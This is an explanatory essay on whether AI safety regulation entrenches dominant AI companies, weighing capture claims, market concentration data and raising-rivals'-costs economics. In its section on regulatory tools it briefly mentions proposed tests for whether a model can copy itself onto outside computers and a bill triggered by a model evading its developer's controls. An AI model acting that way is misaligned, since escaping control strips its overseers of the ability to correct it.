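# Does AI safety regulation entrench dominant AI companies? The progressive and antitrust critique

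## What is the objection, and what is being regulated?

AI safety regulation consists of existing and proposed laws that govern the most capable AI systems to prevent catastrophes, such as an AI-aided biological attack, a hugely destructive cyberattack, or a system escaping its developer's control. Since 2023, AI ethics researchers, trade unionists and competition lawyers have objected to much of it because of who shapes the rules and what the rules leave out, though few of them think AI is harmless.

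In its strongest form, the objection is that the few companies building the most powerful AI also warn that it could kill a great many people, and present themselves to legislators as the experts on preventing this. On this view, the resulting rules require tests, audits and paperwork that a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can easily pay for and a newcomer cannot. Legislators who spend their time on future disasters neglect the people whom AI systems already misjudge, underpay or monitor at work, and nobody asks whether a few companies should hold this much power.

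Critics usually make this case in one breath, but it contains four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

1. Large companies write the rules. Bill drafts, lobbying records and the membership of standards bodies bear on this.
2. The rules cost rivals more than they cost incumbents, the companies already established in the market. The test is what compliance costs relative to a company's size, and which companies a law covers at all.
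3. Catastrophic risk displaces present harms, meaning harms already occurring, such as discrimination, surveillance, unsafe products and worse pay or conditions. This is a claim about attention, so surveys and the record of what legislatures pass are relevant.
4. Safety law leaves market power alone. Here one can mostly read the statutes.

The first claim is that of regulatory capture, meaning that an industry steers the rules or the regulators toward its own interests. Capture is a separate question from costs to rivals, because a company can draft a rule that costs its rivals nothing, and an independent legislator can draft one that ruins them. Only the claim about costs, if true, would show that safety law itself causes entrenchment, a lasting reduction in rivals' ability to challenge an incumbent. A law that ignores market power may leave existing dominance unchanged.

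### Frontier models and the ladder of rules

Most safety proposals apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The same model can write software, draft a contract and answer questions about drug interactions, so a law cannot easily classify it by use. Laws usually identify these models by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train them.

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023 that a compute threshold would be the easiest way to decide which AI models to regulate, though the number would have to change, for example by falling as developers find more efficient algorithms (transcript in Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2024). He preferred a capability threshold, which would cover any model able to do certain things, and suggested two offhand: manipulating people's beliefs and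 helping to create novel biological agents. A capability threshold fits the danger better but is harder to apply, because someone has to test the model before anyone knows whether the law covers it.

A coverage threshold is the level of compute, revenue or spending below which a law does not apply, and it largely determines who pays for compliance. Altman asked senators to exempt small startups, open-source projects and independent researchers from the licensing regime, and said the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. If a law follows that design, the complaint about costs can only be about companies near the threshold or hoping to cross it.

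It matters just as much what the law demands of the companies it covers. The main kinds of rule form a rough ladder.

Disclosure is the least demanding kind of regulation. It requires a company to publish or report information such as its test results, known risks or safety plan. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee hearing, suggested scorecards and an equivalent of nutrition labels. Under a pure disclosure rule, the company may still release the model, however bad the results.

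Mandatory testing laws require a company to run particular tests or let outsiders run them. Requiring a company to test a model is very different from requiring the model to pass. Altman proposed tests that a model must pass before deployment, including one for whether it can copy itself and escape onto outside computers, with independent experts auditing the results.

Under licensing, the law forbids an activity until a public authority permits it. Altman wanted a new agency to license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and to revoke the licenses of developers who broke safety standards. Senator Lindsey Graham compared this to the permission needed to build a nuclear plant. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and AI entrepreneur who testified beside Altman, preferred a model like drug approval, in which the maker must show that the benefits outweigh the harms.

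The most drastic regulatory power is to block a model's release or recall a model already in use, but how strict it is in practice depends on what triggers it. In October 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was circulating a draft federal bill that included such a power. Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, quotes Politico's account of the trigger: a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damages, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. A blocking power that narrow could well trouble a developer less than an ordinary licensing requirement would.

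Merchant, a journalist who covers technology and labor, calls the bill capture for exactly that reason. On this account it would require Anthropic to change almost nothing while draining the political will for something stronger. The essay overreaches in treating the trigger as legal permission to cause any smaller harm, since a limit on one government power does not by itself repeal the rest of the law. (The bill would also override some state laws, which makes the worry less fanciful than it sounds.)

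This complaint is in tension with the one about costs, because a rule that requires nothing of Anthropic presumably requires nothing of a startup either. Marcus combined the two at the Senate Judiciary Committee hearing, when he warned of a show of regulation in which nothing really happens except that the burden keeps small companies out. A law could have that effect if it generated paperwork without improving safety, but a critic who alleges this has to show both the burden on small companies and the lack of any safety benefit.

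### The critics

The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of the technology industry, is the most prominent institution among AI ethics researchers in this debate. Its 2025 report *Artificial Power* points to automated decisions in banking, hiring, criminal justice and immigration enforcement, where the people affected often cannot see the system or contest its decisions. The report traces these harms to corporate power. The institute is less concerned with whether ChatGPT is useful than with whether OpenAI's unaccountable power, linked to Microsoft's, is good for society. The institute does not dismiss safety. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, separates real safety concerns from what the institute's *Press* page calls unsubstantiated extinction claims, and points to the established discipline of risk assessment.

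Unions focus first on lost jobs, lower pay, surveillance, and algorithmic management, in which software assigns, times and grades people's work. The AI Now Institute shares this concern and argues that the gains from AI go to companies while such tools make work unstable and unsafe. Organized labor had only a small part in the 2023 hearing. The witnesses were two company executives and Marcus, and the Senate Judiciary Committee record includes a letter from Ed Stackhouse, a member of the Alphabet Workers Union.

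The lawyers take an antimonopoly, or neo-Brandeisian, approach, which holds that law should limit concentrated private power itself and not only its effect on prices. In *An Antimonopoly Approach*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) connect the structure of the AI industry to national resilience, economic inequality and democracy, and favor setting rules in advance over waiting for damage. The approach's best-known advocate is Lina Khan, who from 2021 to 2025 chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency. Its advocates disagree about open-source software. In November 2023 Axios reported Khan's view that it could be the key to competition in AI, whereas Narechania and Sitaraman write of the "false promise" of open-source competition.

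The three groups are allies, but they have different goals, so they mean different things when they say that safety law neglects what matters. Breaking up every large AI company could leave a hiring algorithm as discriminatory as before, and more competition among surveillance software companies would do little for a warehouse worker.

### The safety advocates and the companies

The "AI safety" camp includes both independent organizations and AI companies, though critics sometimes speak of it as one lobby. Independent organizations such as the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with technologies that could threaten human existence, have no AI product to sell. The companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build frontier models and say they want rules for them.

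The independent advocates' case rests largely on the idea that developers are in a race. A paper by Amanda Askell and others, as summarized by Lawfare, describes falling safety standards as a collective action problem in which every developer would be better off if all were careful, but each believes it gains by cutting corners. Each also tends to think it is more careful than its rivals, and so carries on. If this is right, appeals to conscience will fail and someone has to bind all the developers at once.

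In the spring of 2023 the two wings disagreed about whether to keep training more powerful systems. The independent Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause, for six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. OpenAI wanted to continue under a license. Asked about the letter at the Senate Judiciary Committee hearing, Altman said its framing was wrong and argued for audits and safety standards instead.

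The separation is imperfect, though. Askell has worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Elon Musk, who signed the pause letter, owns the AI company xAI. Critics can fairly question the field's independence when its members move in and out of the companies they hope to restrain.

The large incumbents also disagreed with each other. IBM's representative at the hearing, Christina Montgomery, declined to support the licensing regime that another incumbent had just requested. She opposed a new agency and asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, with existing regulators in the lead.

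### From the licensing testimony to the slowdown calls

The 2023 hearing was the first prominent occasion when the leader of a major AI company asked Congress for licensing. Senator Richard Durbin could not recall large corporations ever coming to senators to "plead with us to regulate them." At the same hearing, Senator Josh Hawley said that agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they regulate, and proposed letting injured people sue AI companies instead. Blumenthal warned that rules can help "the big guys to get bigger." Altman had already acknowledged this risk, telling the Senate Judiciary Committee that one danger of regulation was a burden that OpenAI could handle but a smaller company could not.

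By that autumn, antitrust specialists were making the charge directly. Tim Wu, a former competition adviser in the Biden White House, wrote in the *New York Times* that under the strictest regulation, only companies like Google, Microsoft and Apple, and their closest partners, would remain in the field. Axios also quoted him saying it "may not be a coincidence" that these companies had argued hardest for regulation. Their support for regulation is a reasonable ground for suspicion but weak proof of self-interest, because a company that sincerely feared its own product would ask for regulation too.

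In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have imposed documentation and review requirements on the largest developers. Much of the industry fought the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* notes that within fifteen months Altman went from calling regulation essential to lobbying against a minor safety provision. The institute takes the episode as proof that the companies' enthusiasm for rules was shallow, which seems right. But the episode also counts against the simplest version of the capture charge, because if safety rules protect OpenAI from competition, OpenAI had a reason to welcome this bill. A narrower version of the charge, that large companies support the rules they help to draft and resist the others, is more plausible.

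In 2025, California enacted a successor, SB 53, and New York passed its RAISE Act. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives." A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down, and Altman and Musk quickly agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

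Amodei also suggested that the largest companies be allowed to coordinate, which antitrust law might forbid. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, called this "cartelization" and said the companies more likely wanted a slowdown because of their heavy spending than because of safety. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

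### How the libertarian objection differs

Critics on the political right make much of the same argument. In Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, the economist Bruce Yandle applies to Altman's testimony his decades-old theory of "bootleggers and Baptists." According to the theory, regulation lasts when one group supports it for moral reasons and another for money, as preachers and illegal liquor sellers both gained from bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Yandle allows that Altman's moral concerns may be sincere, but argues that OpenAI would also profit from helping to set the standards that everyone else must meet. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, goes further and argues that no capture is necessary because big business created the regulations in the first place.

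The two camps agree on the problem but disagree about the remedy. Yandle fears that ongoing collaboration between regulators and companies will stifle new products, and trusts market competition, backed by courts, property rights and common law. The progressive critics want more regulation of large companies. The AI Now Institute criticizes SB 1047 as narrow but still regrets its defeat. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls President Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but also warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Khan dismissed a "constitution" that AI leaders had signed to police themselves, called the industry's record of self-regulation "a proven failure" and urged Congress to act (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026). Wimbish and Dayen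 would start with existing laws.

This creates a problem for the progressive critics, because anyone who dislikes regulation can borrow their argument. When President Biden issued an executive order on AI in 2023, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz joined Meta and others in a letter warning that its reporting requirements would undermine "the next generation of AI innovation." Axios presented the letter and Wu's essay as part of the same emerging debate about competition. Yet Meta was not a small rival in need of protection, and the AI Now Institute counts it among the handful of companies whose power the public should contest.

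## How concentrated is the AI industry?

A rule can entrench only companies that already hold a strong position, so the critics' charge depends partly on which companies hold one today. The AI supply chain has four main levels. Chip designers sell processors to cloud companies, which install them in data centers and rent the computing power to model developers. The developers use it to train and run their models, and application companies build products on those models. One company dominates chips, three lead the cloud market, a handful compete to make the best models, and thousands sell applications. Google works at all four levels.

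### Chips

Nvidia, an American chip designer, had about 90% of the market for AI accelerators, the processors that train and run models, according to *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), an August article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). Its best accelerators sold for about $30,000 each, at a profit margin of 75%, about 20 percentage points above its nearest competitor's. Such margins suggest that buyers have few good alternatives. Nvidia has also reserved advanced manufacturing capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes its chips, and a rival with a better design would still need capacity to manufacture it.

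Many companies are trying to compete with Nvidia. AMD, the second-largest maker of this kind of processor, more than doubled its data center revenue in a year, to $6.7 billion a quarter, and about 150 companies are working on more than 200 designs. Google and Amazon, two of Nvidia's main customers, now sell their own chips. Many challengers are focusing on inference, the running of finished models for users, but *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition* (Chen, 2026) describes Nvidia's dominance spreading there too. The exception is China, where domestic chips now make up more than half of the market, although Nvidia still leads in training frontier models (Li, 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*).

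The 90% figure probably overstates Nvidia's share of computing power, because sales figures tend to miss chips that a company builds for its own use. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Google owns the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 processors, or roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing power. TPUs, the chips that Google designs itself, account for almost 4 million of that 5 million. On those numbers, Google's chips supply about a fifth of the world total, so Nvidia can supply at most about four fifths.

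Google's chips free it from relying on Nvidia, but they may help other AI developers less. The Economist's *Google challenges Nvidia dominance as AI chips shift* points out that Google may be tempted to keep its chip prices high to hold back competitors.

### The cloud, and how to measure concentration

Companies spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Synergy Research Group estimated that Amazon held 26% of the market, Microsoft 19% and Google 16% (Haranas, 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q3*).

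Economists usually condense such a list into the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, which is the sum of the squared market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Each s is one company's share in percent. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and ten equal companies score 1,000. Squaring gives large companies extra weight, so a market with one giant and many dwarfs scores much higher than one with the same number of equals. For the cloud, the calculation looks like this:

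| Company | Share (%) | Share squared |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 26 | 676 |
| Microsoft | 19 | 361 |
| Google | 16 | 256 |
| Alibaba | 4 | 16 |
| Oracle | 4 | 16 |
| SpaceX/xAI | 3 | 9 |
| Anthropic | 2 | 4 |
| CoreWeave | 2 | 4 |
| Salesforce | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 78 | 1,346 |

Cloud companies with market shares of about 1% or less make up the remaining 22% of the market and can add only about 22 points, so the cloud market's Herfindahl-Hirschman index is roughly 1,350. That is well below 1,800, the level above which the 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market as highly concentrated. In the accelerator market, Nvidia's 90% share of sales would alone contribute 8,100 points.

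The cloud market has not become steadily more concentrated either. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) shows the top three providers with 61% of spending in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 63% in 2025, but their share was back to 61% in the 2026 figures. Over the last year, Amazon lost three points of market share and Google gained three. Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, entered the top ten for the first time.

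An HHI is only as good as its definition of the market, though, and this one lumps ordinary data storage together with the specialized computing that AI needs. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The part of the cloud that matters most to a model developer is therefore more concentrated than the whole, and was becoming more so. (The eight-point rise deserves some caution. In *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI explains that its confidence intervals for chip numbers mostly span a factor of two.)

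The index also treats every company as an independent rival. The table lists Anthropic as a competitor of Amazon and Google, but Anthropic rents most of its computing power from them, and both have invested in it.

### Models and applications

Market shares for AI models are hard to measure because many people use the models for free and large companies bundle them with other products. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent on access to language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Those three shares alone give an HHI of 2,770, well into the highly concentrated range. But Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, the estimate is a year old, and it leaves out consumers, among whom OpenAI's ChatGPT is much stronger.

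Contracts for computing power also suggest concentration, though this measure has a different bias. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) adds up signed contracts and finds that two buyers dominate, OpenAI with $730.4 billion and Anthropic with $671.5 billion. This method overstates their share of computing power, because a developer like Google, which owns its data centers, has little need to sign such contracts.

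The market for AI applications is highly competitive. *The Vibrant AI Competitive Landscape*, prepared for a congressional hearing in April 2025 by Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which campaigns for lighter regulation, cites an industry map of 2,011 companies, 578 of them new since the previous year's edition. It also notes that Accenture, the largest provider of generative AI services to businesses, had only 7% of that market. However, application companies depend on model suppliers that may launch competing products at any time.

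### Why there may be room for only a few model developers

In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) argue that the market for the most capable foundation models, which are general-purpose models that others can adapt, tends toward natural monopoly. In a natural monopoly, one company can supply the market more cheaply than two or more could.

The argument starts with the high cost of training a model and the low cost of serving one more user. In an invented example, training costs $1 billion and each answer costs one cent. A company that sells a billion answers has to charge $1.01 apiece to break even, while a company that sells 100 billion can charge two cents. If two companies split the same customers, society pays for training twice, and producing the answers costs the same as before.

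According to Brookings's summary of the paper, one company can also make several models for different uses more cheaply than several companies can, early leaders have an advantage if they keep investing, and talent, data and computing power are all scarce. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, adds that using a model can improve it, because users generate data and feedback. Google can also put its assistant on Android phones, and Microsoft can put one into Office, while a startup has to find its own customers.

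The cost argument has three weak points. It depends on customers regarding models as more or less interchangeable, but one buyer may want the best model for programming and another the cheapest one for translation. It also depends on training being a one-time cost, but a lead in AI lasts only until the next generation of models, when every developer has to pay again. Finally, as models use more computing power to answer hard questions, running costs grow relative to training costs, which reduces the advantage of size.

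Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk, researchers at the think tank RAND, examined the same question in 2024. As outlined in Coggle's *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market*, they set general criteria for a natural monopoly, described how companies produce foundation models, adapted the criteria to that process, and then applied them to the market for models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini. This order is sensible because high training costs alone do not establish a natural monopoly; car factories are expensive too, and the world has many carmakers.

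Korinek and Vipra became more cautious in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), a revised version of the 2023 paper. They describe "fierce competition" among the leading developers and present concentration as something that may come later. They worry that the market could tip, meaning that a small lead could grow until one company has nearly the whole market, and that companies active at several levels of the supply chain could favor their own products. But as the wiki entry *Korinek & Vipra — Concentrating Intelligence* notes, some of their evidence counts against these worries, since developers were selling close to cost and a newcomer had reached the top ranks in 17 months.

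Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj are more pessimistic, and their argument does not depend on training costs. They ask whether companies can keep their discoveries to themselves, and whether entrants need specialized infrastructure or skills that incumbents can restrict access to. They argue that even if ideas spread quickly, tight control of that infrastructure and those skills will probably produce a concentrated market. This seems to fit the industry in 2026 better than a pure natural monopoly explanation, because knowledge of how to build a good model has spread much further than data centers have.

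The journal panel's summary of Korinek and Vipra's work, in Economic Policy's *AI monopolies*, warns that AI monopolies could become powerful enough to determine the course of regulation. On this account, market power leads to regulatory capture, so keeping safety laws weak would not prevent it.

### The ties between model and cloud companies

Cloud companies have invested billions of dollars in model developers, which have in turn promised to spend heavily on their investors' clouds. For example, Amazon put another $4 billion into Anthropic in November 2024 and became its primary training partner, according to the timeline in KubeDojo's *The Monopoly*.

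The sums have since grown much larger. AIStockWire counts about $300 billion in contracts for Microsoft, most of it from OpenAI, and $248 billion for Amazon from OpenAI and Anthropic together. It classes $441.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments as non-cancelable. These include agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft under which Anthropic pays a minimum whether or not it uses the computing power, though it may leave if the supplier seriously breaches the agreement and fails to fix the breach. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the non-cancelable commitments would take about eleven years to use up.

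Contracts of this size limit a developer's freedom to change suppliers and tie up capacity that a smaller developer might have wanted. They also constrain the suppliers. The roughly $300 billion that AIStockWire lists for Oracle comes entirely from OpenAI, and a supplier that relies so heavily on one customer has little leverage over it.

The ties have also loosened in one respect. OpenAI originally depended on Microsoft alone for cloud computing, but it wanted more computing power than one supplier could provide. The two companies revised their agreement in October 2025. According to KubeDojo, they changed it again in April 2026, replacing exclusive terms with a "primary" partnership and a non-exclusive license.

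### What the competition authorities found

Competition authorities began studying the AI market in 2023, unusually early for a new industry. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened a review of foundation models that May and reported in September. It thought the market could still develop well or badly, and proposed principles such as continuing access to inputs and a real choice of models. The CMA was more worried when it published an update in April 2024. It had mapped more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. It feared that companies might restrict access to critical inputs, use their hold on consumer and business markets to steer customers toward their own AI, and extend their power through the partnerships.

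In the United States, the FTC looked at fewer deals in more depth. In January 2024 it ordered Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to hand over information about their partnerships, including internal documents unavailable to outside researchers. The January 2025 staff report described Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had received shares of revenue, consultation rights, some control or exclusivity rights, and commitments from the AI developers to spend much of the invested money on their cloud services. FTC staff saw three possible harms. Other developers could lose access to computing power and engineers, the partners could find it costly to switch clouds, and the cloud companies could learn technical and commercial secrets that their competitors could not. The report did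 not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

France's Autorité de la concurrence held a public consultation and published its opinion in June 2024. It paid more attention to chips than the others did, especially to CUDA, Nvidia's programming software. Many developers rely on CUDA, which makes it hard for them to switch to another company's processors. The opinion also discussed the free cloud credits that large companies give to startups, which are generous at first but can lock them in.

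The Japan Fair Trade Commission published a discussion paper in October 2024, invited comments, and followed it with a fuller report in June 2025. It considered refusals of access, companies favoring or bundling their own products, and partnerships that secure scarce staff. South Korea's Fair Trade Commission surveyed companies for its December 2024 report and raised similar concerns, including deals that may escape merger review. The Competition Commission of India reported in October 2025 that most of the Indian startups it surveyed built applications. Its report gave more space than the others to algorithms that could help companies collude on prices.

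In a joint statement in July 2024, the European Commission, the CMA, the FTC and the US Department of Justice identified much the same dangers as the CMA had: concentrated control of inputs, the extension of existing market power, and partnerships that could make both worse. The agencies endorsed fair dealing, interoperability and choice, but took on no new powers or duties.

The agreement among these authorities is weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they read one another's work and were mostly describing what could happen. Their enforcement record is more limited. The CMA examined Microsoft's ties with OpenAI and Mistral, and Anthropic's with Amazon and Google, and concluded each time that the deal fell outside its merger rules. It treated Microsoft's hiring of most of the staff of Inflection, a model developer, as a merger but cleared it.

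Authorities and courts have acted more readily where an older monopoly was connected to AI. France fined Google €250 million in March 2024 in a dispute with news publishers, partly because Google had used their content to train its chatbot without telling them. In September 2025 a US judge, who had earlier found that Google illegally monopolized internet search, barred it from exclusive distribution contracts for search or its Gemini assistant. In December 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Meta was shutting rival AI assistants out of WhatsApp.

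### The case that competition is healthy

*Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that in August 2026 FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson called competition among developers of large language models "pretty ferocious", pointing to almost weekly releases from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. He saw more danger in chips, energy and construction, where an existing monopoly could squeeze model developers or a company could buy control of a chokepoint.

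This view has considerable merit. Chilson notes that 11 developers had GPT-4-level models in 2024, a year after OpenAI released GPT-4, and that developers often cut their prices when a competitor launches something new. The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are only some months behind the most advanced models. Their availability limits what a leading developer can charge for all but its newest models, and lets a startup build a product without asking OpenAI or Anthropic for permission.

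Rapid releases show that the existing developers compete hard, but they are weak evidence that a new one could join them. Asked whether four or five major developers were enough, Ferguson gave no number and said that the cost of building a competitive model appeared to be falling. This is true of matching last year's best model, but staying at the frontier takes more money each year. You finds that Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. A newcomer can therefore match last year's best model quite cheaply and still be unable to afford to compete at the frontier.

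Low prices may not last either. If developers undercut one another until prices barely cover the cost of running their models, nobody earns back the cost of training them, and the richest companies survive. John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, told Haranas that many of the new cloud providers would struggle to make a profit and that consolidation would follow. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, similarly warns that a crash across the AI industry, like those of the railroad era, could let dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

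Safety law did not create this pattern. Nvidia and the three big cloud companies were already in the lead when California and New York passed their frontier AI laws in 2025, and those laws regulate model developers, not sellers of chips or computing power. But they do apply to frontier model development, where a few companies still compete hard and entry is already expensive, so a badly designed rule could do real damage there.

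## How can a safety rule protect large companies from smaller rivals?

The most direct way is to charge every company the same amount. Suppose a law makes each developer write a safety plan, pay auditors and keep records, and that this costs F = $10 million a year whatever the company's size. For a company with annual revenue R, the burden is

F / R

which comes to 2% for a company with revenue of $500 million and 0.02% for one with $50 billion. If both earn a profit of 10% on sales, the rule takes a fifth of the smaller company's profit and a five-hundredth of the larger one's.

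The calculation holds only for costs that do not grow with the business. A duty to investigate every serious complaint grows roughly in line with the number of customers, so it weighs about equally on both companies. A newcomer with nothing to sell yet also has no revenue to compare with F, so a better measure is how much F adds to the cost of getting started. If it costs $1 billion to train a competitive frontier model, a $10 million rule adds 1%, which will rarely deter anyone from trying. The same rule would probably force a startup that planned to spend $2 million adapting an open-weight model to give up. The complaint about fixed costs is therefore weak for frontier models but strong against any law that also covers much less expensive projects.

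Mid-sized firms carry the heaviest compliance load, although F/R alone would put it on the smallest firms. In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi and Zhang (2022) found that American firms spend an average of 1.34% of their wage bill on compliance work. The share rises with firm size up to about 500 employees and then falls. The published version puts the burden on firms of that size 47% above the smallest firms' and 18% above the largest firms'. The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business* lists three likely causes: fixed costs, tiered rules that spare small firms, and uneven enforcement. The figures cover only wages at existing firms, so they miss any company that the rules stopped from opening. Still, they suggest that mid-sized challengers are most at risk, since they are large enough for the law to cover but too small to spread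 the cost.

### Raising rivals' costs

An incumbent has to pay for the rule too, so it is not obvious why it would want one. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, gave an answer for an industry with one dominant company and a fringe of small competitors. When the small companies' costs go up, they sell less, the price rises, and the dominant company collects the higher price on everything it sells. It gains if

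price rise × incumbent's sales > incumbent's own added cost

where the price rise is the one that would follow if the incumbent kept its sales unchanged.

In a hypothetical market for AI subscriptions, customers buy 100 million at $100 a year, 60 million from the incumbent and 40 million from small rivals. Each $1 increase in price reduces demand by 1 million subscriptions and leads the rivals to supply 1 million more. A safety rule then adds $10 to the rivals' cost of serving each additional subscriber, so they offer 10 million fewer subscriptions at any given price. If the incumbent keeps selling 60 million, the price rises to $105, customers buy 95 million, and the rivals' sales fall to 35 million.

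The incumbent takes in an extra $300 million ($5 × 60 million). If the rule costs it $100 million, it ends up $200 million better off, but if the rule costs it $400 million, it loses $100 million and has good reason to fight the bill.

Salop and Scheffman compared raising rivals' costs with predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss until its rivals go under. Unlike predatory pricing, this strategy requires no period of losses and works even if every rival survives. It may also be cheap, as in their example of a mandatory product standard that shuts rivals out and costs the dominant company almost nothing.

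The incumbent's gain depends heavily on how easily customers can switch to an alternative. Suppose a free open-weight model is available, and each extra dollar on the price drives away nine million customers instead of one million. The price then rises by only $1, and the incumbent takes in an extra $60 million. If complying with the rule costs it $100 million, the rule leaves it worse off.

The effect also depends on the kind of cost the rule imposes. The $10 in the example is a cost per subscriber, which feeds directly into prices. Many safety duties impose a fixed cost instead, because a company writes one plan, or tests a model once, however many subscriptions it sells. A fixed cost does not change the price while all the rivals stay in business. It helps the incumbent only if F is large enough to drive some of them out or keep new ones from entering.

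*Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1986) presents a more general model in which the consequences can be less harmful. The price can even fall if the rule makes the remaining rivals respond more strongly to price changes, and total welfare can rise or fall. The model leaves out effects on demand, though a rule that led hospitals or banks to trust AI more could enlarge the market for everyone. It also assumes that the incumbent can set the level of regulation itself, so it explains well why a company might want a rule but not how the company would get one.

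### Waiting for permission

Licensing also costs companies money through delay, which is easy to overlook because compliance budgets don't include it. A newcomer that borrows $1 billion at 10% to train a model and then waits six months for a license owes $50 million in interest before it sells anything. Meanwhile, its model loses value as the next generation approaches. An incumbent has to wait for approval of its new model too, but it can keep selling its old one.

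A licensing agency also has discretion, and it can favor established companies without being corrupt. Most of the research on this concerns drug approval. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) models a regulator that learns about products over time under changing political pressure, and finds that larger firms can receive protection even from an agency that no producer controls. *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* (Carpenter, Moffitt, Moore and colleagues, 2010) shows how the first companies in a market niche can get easier treatment than later ones, even when the later products are better. This could result from capture or from consumer pressure, since patients with no treatment presumably push much harder for the first drug than for the fifth.

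The length of testing also matters. In the model from Carpenter and Ting's *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, short testing leads to wrongful approvals mainly among large firms and wrongful rejections mainly among small ones. Long testing reverses the pattern. A quick, simple test is therefore not necessarily the best one for a startup. Published criteria and a firm deadline for decisions are safer protection because they limit delay and the regulator's discretion.

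### Standards that describe the incumbents

When a rule requires what an incumbent already does, it adds almost nothing to the incumbent's costs, so almost any price rise leaves the incumbent better off. This can happen even if no company plans it, because legislators who need to define good practice naturally look at companies that already have safety practices.

Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* distinguishes specification standards, which prescribe a method, from performance standards, which prescribe a result. A company that already uses the prescribed method, especially one that holds a patent on it, will prefer a specification standard, because a performance standard would let a rival find a cheaper way to get the same result. In AI, a specification standard might require a safety team of a certain size or a particular kind of filter, while a performance standard might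 require a model to refuse 99.9% of requests for help with a biological weapon. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) warns that early rules may also lock in early designs, a serious concern in a field whose methods change every year or two.

Performance standards are hard to write for catastrophic risk, however, because nobody can measure a model's rate of catastrophes the way an inspector measures smoke from a chimney. Refusal tests are a rough substitute. Regulators also have their own reasons to like uniform rules, which Yandle says in *Bootleggers and Baptists* are easier to enforce and leave fewer decisions to get wrong. So a specification standard is weak evidence of an incumbent's influence. It may even help newcomers, since copying a published method is cheaper than inventing one, but it can hurt them if the method depends on a patent, private data or a very large staff.

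### Why would a legislature pass such a rule?

The classic explanation comes from *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) by George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago. The paper argues that industries try to use the state's power to compel people, and that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and mainly benefits it. Industries want subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, help against substitute products, and fixed prices from the state. They usually prefer keeping rivals out to receiving cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it.

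The public loses more from such favors than the industry gains, but voters struggle to stop them. They cannot hold a referendum on every rule, and each of them loses too little from any one rule to study it. The companies have a great deal at stake, so they pay close attention. Dickinson expects the same imbalance to let companies like Google and Facebook shape the technology rules meant to restrain them.

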